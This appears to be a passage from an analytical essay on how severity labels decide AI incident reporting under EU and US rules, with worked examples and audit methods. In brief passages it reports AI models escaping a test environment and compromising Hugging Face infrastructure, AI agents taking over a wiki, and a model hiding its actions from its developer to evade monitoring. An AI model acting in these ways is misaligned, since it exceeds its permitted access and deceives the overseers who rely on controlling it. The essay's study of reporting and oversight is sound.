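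Article 55 already imposes a separate duty on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

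California's SB 53 is also in force, and covers only developers of frontier models. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
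- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The developer has 15 days to notify the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 2027, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and uses California's definition. An earlier version used numerical thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, which would have been easier to check.

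The fourth kind of incident leaves the most room for disagreement because nobody needs to have been hurt. Suppose a model hides its actions from its developer during a cybersecurity test. One labeller could apply the exception for behaviour the test was designed to elicit. Another could say the exception does not apply because the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer. They would also have to agree on whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

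EU cybersecurity law also makes a reporting duty depend on severity. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report "severe incidents" that affect the security of digital products, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

### One event under the EU definition

Suppose that on 10 January 2028 a newly installed AI safety system in a district heating network misreads a sensor and cuts off heating to a neighbourhood for nine hours. An elderly tenant is admitted to hospital with hypothermia, stays overnight and recovers. The provider learns of the outage and the admission the same day.

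One labeller decides that a single night in hospital followed by a full recovery is not serious harm, and blames the tenant's landlord for not repairing a broken window. A second labeller considers hypothermia serious because it can kill, and points out that the Act includes indirect causes. The provider must report by 25 January at the latest if the second labeller is right, but does not have to report if the first is.

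The table shows how the same argument could play out if the facts were slightly different.

| Facts | Reason not to report | Reason to report | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant recovers after a night in hospital | The harm was not serious | Hypothermia is dangerous even if the patient recovers | 25 January |
| The tenant, who had heart disease, dies | The heart disease was the cause | The cold may have contributed | 20 January |
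| Frozen pipes leave two buildings without heating for a month | Repairs restore the service, so the disruption is reversible | A winter month without heating cannot be undone | 12 January |

The two labellers might be only one level apart on a severity scale, but in law that level is the difference between having no duty to report and having a fixed deadline. They could also agree that the provider must report but disagree about why. If one labels the outage as harm to health and the other as disruption of infrastructure, a report filed on 20 January is five days early under the first label and eight days late under the second.

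The label can also affect when the reporting period starts, because the Act measures it from when the provider becomes aware of the "serious incident". A provider that decides on 30 January that the harm was serious might argue that it was not aware of a serious incident before then. The cautious option is to file an incomplete report by the earliest deadline that could apply.

### A system's risk tier

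The example assumes that the heating system is high-risk, but "high-risk" is itself a label. Under the amended Act, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. According to the European Union regulation, the provider determines this purpose, and systems intended solely for "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency" do not qualify. A provider could therefore describe the software that controls the heating valves as a way to save energy.

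The definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, whatever their purpose. This seems to cover the heating system, but labellers could disagree about how much danger is enough. The Commission issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. In the MIT pilot, two reviewers reached a weighted kappa of only 0.56 on the EU risk level, so a second expert could reasonably dispute a company's statement about its own tier.

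### What a cut-off does to a small difference

Payment-card rules already use a severity score to test compliance. A merchant fails if any of its flaws scores 4.0 or higher on CVSS. Under FIRST's rules, the flaw that reveals a server's version should not make a merchant fail, but in the 196-person survey, 82 of the 97 people who scored it rated it Medium or higher, which would.

A cut-off treats a flaw that scores 4.1 the same as one that scores 9.8, and treats one that scores 3.9 as harmless. Disagreement changes the result only when it moves a score across the cut-off, and a single disputed answer can do that when the score is close. The cross-site scripting flaw that scored between 5.4 and 7.2, depending on two answers, counts as High under only one of the four combinations of those answers.

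The claim "no critical findings" is also fragile because a single Critical rating defeats it. In the survey, 11 of 97 participants rated the same cross-site scripting flaw Critical, although the NVD rates it Medium. Suppose a product has ten flaws like this, each scored by a different participant chosen at random. The chance that none gets a Critical rating is (86/97)¹⁰, or about 30 per cent. If one randomly chosen participant gives all ten the same rating, the chance is about 89 per cent. The claim also favours companies that test less, since they find fewer flaws that anyone could rate Critical.

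A claim that a company fixed all high-severity issues within 30 days depends on labels too. Suppose a company has ten High issues and fixes eight in time. If it then rescores the two late ones from 7.2 to 6.5, they become Medium, and its record improves from eight out of ten to eight out of eight, even though it fixed nothing sooner. The new scores may still be right, because engineers learn more about a flaw while they work on it.

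### Honest disagreement and self-interest

A company that labels its own incidents can settle doubtful cases in its own favour without making any single decision that is clearly wrong. Suppose it records 100 events in a year. Ten are clearly reportable, 60 are clearly not, and independent experts would split evenly over the other 30. An unbiased company would report about half of the doubtful events, for a total of about 25. A company that treated every doubtful event as not reportable would report only ten.

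Measuring agreement inside the company would not reveal this, because two employees who apply the same lenient reading could agree on all 100 events and have a kappa of 1. When people with no stake in the result disagree honestly, some of their labels should be too strict and some too lenient, although honest people can also share a bias.

A self-interested label can be more accurate than most. The survey participant who admitted choosing Physical as the attack vector, to force a Low score for a minor flaw, gave a false answer. But the resulting score was closer to what FIRST's rules require than most participants' scores were. An auditor should therefore check separately whether a label is right and whether the labeller had a reason to prefer it.

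Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that companies have "every commercial reason" to read the EU's threshold narrowly. But in Hennis's main example, OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. It is doubtful that the event met the definition, because nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading would have looked bad after OpenAI had said publicly that it needed to disclose more. Reputation may therefore encourage companies to report events that the public already knows about, but it gives them much less reason to report doubtful events that nobody outside the company has noticed.

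The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models tries to reduce the downsides of reporting. According to Hennis, its signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The code also requires providers to define separate responsibilities for owning a risk and for providing assurance about it, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This makes it less likely that the manager whose product caused an incident will have the final say on its label. But the person providing assurance may still work for the same company, so the separation reduces the conflict of interest without removing it.

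### Whether disclosures cover the main risks

Some claims rest on thousands of labels. US securities law requires companies to disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how well these disclosures match the AI incidents involving the companies. They collected 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. A language model sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the MIT repository's 24 subdomains.

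For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had company filings from both before and after the event. In half of these incidents (950), the company had not disclosed that type of risk at either time. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, but only 2 per cent of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the information ecosystem. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

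Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels. Its agreement with a human coder, measured by kappa, was 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages from filings. Those figures are high, but each combines several kinds of label, and the study does not report agreement between two people. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, relabelled a tenth of the incidents. The kappa between the two models was about 0.9 for the type of risk but fell as low as 0.66 for which organisation had deployed the system.

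Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether the matched passages described the harm. Two models, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, read 94 incidents that the study counts as covered, and each accepted 89 of the matches. The study doesn't report whether human readers agreed, and models from the same company may make the same mistakes. Opus classed only 46 passages as specific to the kind of system or use involved and another 43 as general, such as Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed". Incidents covered both before and after the event make up 44.5 per cent of the total. If only specific passages counted, and the sample is typical, that share would fall to about 22 per cent.

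How broad the categories are probably matters more than these labelling errors. The table shows the share of incidents that count as undisclosed when a match requires the same subdomain, the same broad domain, or only a mention of harm from AI.

| What counts as a match | All incidents | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subdomain (24) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain (7) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
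| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

With seven domains, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers counts as disclosing harm to the information ecosystem. A company could therefore make its disclosures look more complete by choosing broader categories. The finding that social system harms are disclosed less is fairly secure because it holds at every level, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the categories.

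A company that leaves a type of risk undisclosed has not necessarily broken the law. A harm can be serious for the public without being material to investors, especially in a company as large as Alphabet. The researchers also examined only passages that name AI or an AI technique, so they would not have counted a general warning about faulty products. A company could truthfully state that it discloses its material risks while leaving out most of the ways its systems harm other people.

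### The lawyers' reply

Lawyers could answer that the law has always used vague words, and that courts apply "reasonable" and "serious" every day without calculating kappa. For example, the US Supreme Court tied "material" to the judgement of a reasonable investor in cases from 1976 and 1988, and later disputes added detail. As Allmendinger and colleagues describe, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reached settlements with Facebook, Altaba (formerly Yahoo) and Pearson after they presented a risk as hypothetical when it had already occurred. Appeal courts still differ on how far that principle goes, but companies now have notice of the risk. The SEC has also stated that it does not second-guess good-faith judgements about disclosing incidents, which gives honest disagreement some protection.

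The EU is setting up similar procedures. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase fines that the AI Office imposes on the companies it supervises, and the AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance. Authorities can also ask questions before opening a formal case. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026.

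This reply is convincing for disputes that reach an authority or a court, because one binding decision can settle where the threshold lies, which raters cannot do by discussing a codebook. It is much weaker for incidents that nobody reports. When a company labels an event "not serious", the authority usually has nothing to review and the company has nothing to appeal, so precedents will come mostly from events that companies reported or journalists uncovered. The Act also does not require authorities to publish the reports they receive, as Mengesha and colleagues note, so companies learn little from each other's doubtful cases. The AI Office could help by publishing anonymised summaries of borderline reports, with its view of each.

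### Evidence an auditor could ask for

An auditor could have outside experts relabel a random sample of a company's events without seeing the company's own labels. The sample must include events that the company decided not to report. Suppose the experts review 60 unreported events and find none that the company should have reported. The share of unreported events that it should have reported is then probably below about 5 per cent, since three divided by the sample size gives a rough upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. If the company has 2,000 unreported events, that could still be as many as 100. The auditor should therefore also select extra events close to the reporting threshold and analyse them separately.

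The direction of the disagreements matters as much as their number. Suppose the company and the experts disagree about 20 events, and the company chose the milder label for 17 of them. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a result at least this favourable to the company would occur in about one in 780 audits. The result would therefore be strong evidence that the company uses a higher threshold than the experts. It would not prove bad faith, because the company may know facts that the experts don't or honestly read the rule differently.

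The auditor can look for self-interest by comparing labels that affect a claim with labels that do not. If a company promises to fix High issues within 30 days, new technical information should lead it to downgrade some issues it fixed on time as well as some it fixed late. If it downgrades 2 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, mostly in the last days before the deadline, it needs a good explanation. Difficult flaws take longer to fix and may need more rescoring, so the experts should check the downgrades without knowing which issues were late.

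These tests require a company to record, from the start, the rules in force when it labelled each event, the answers behind each score, and the date, author and reason for every change. The auditor should also ask for a table showing how well labellers agreed on cases near the cut-off, since a high overall kappa gives a customer little reason to believe a claim that depends on two or three difficult cases.
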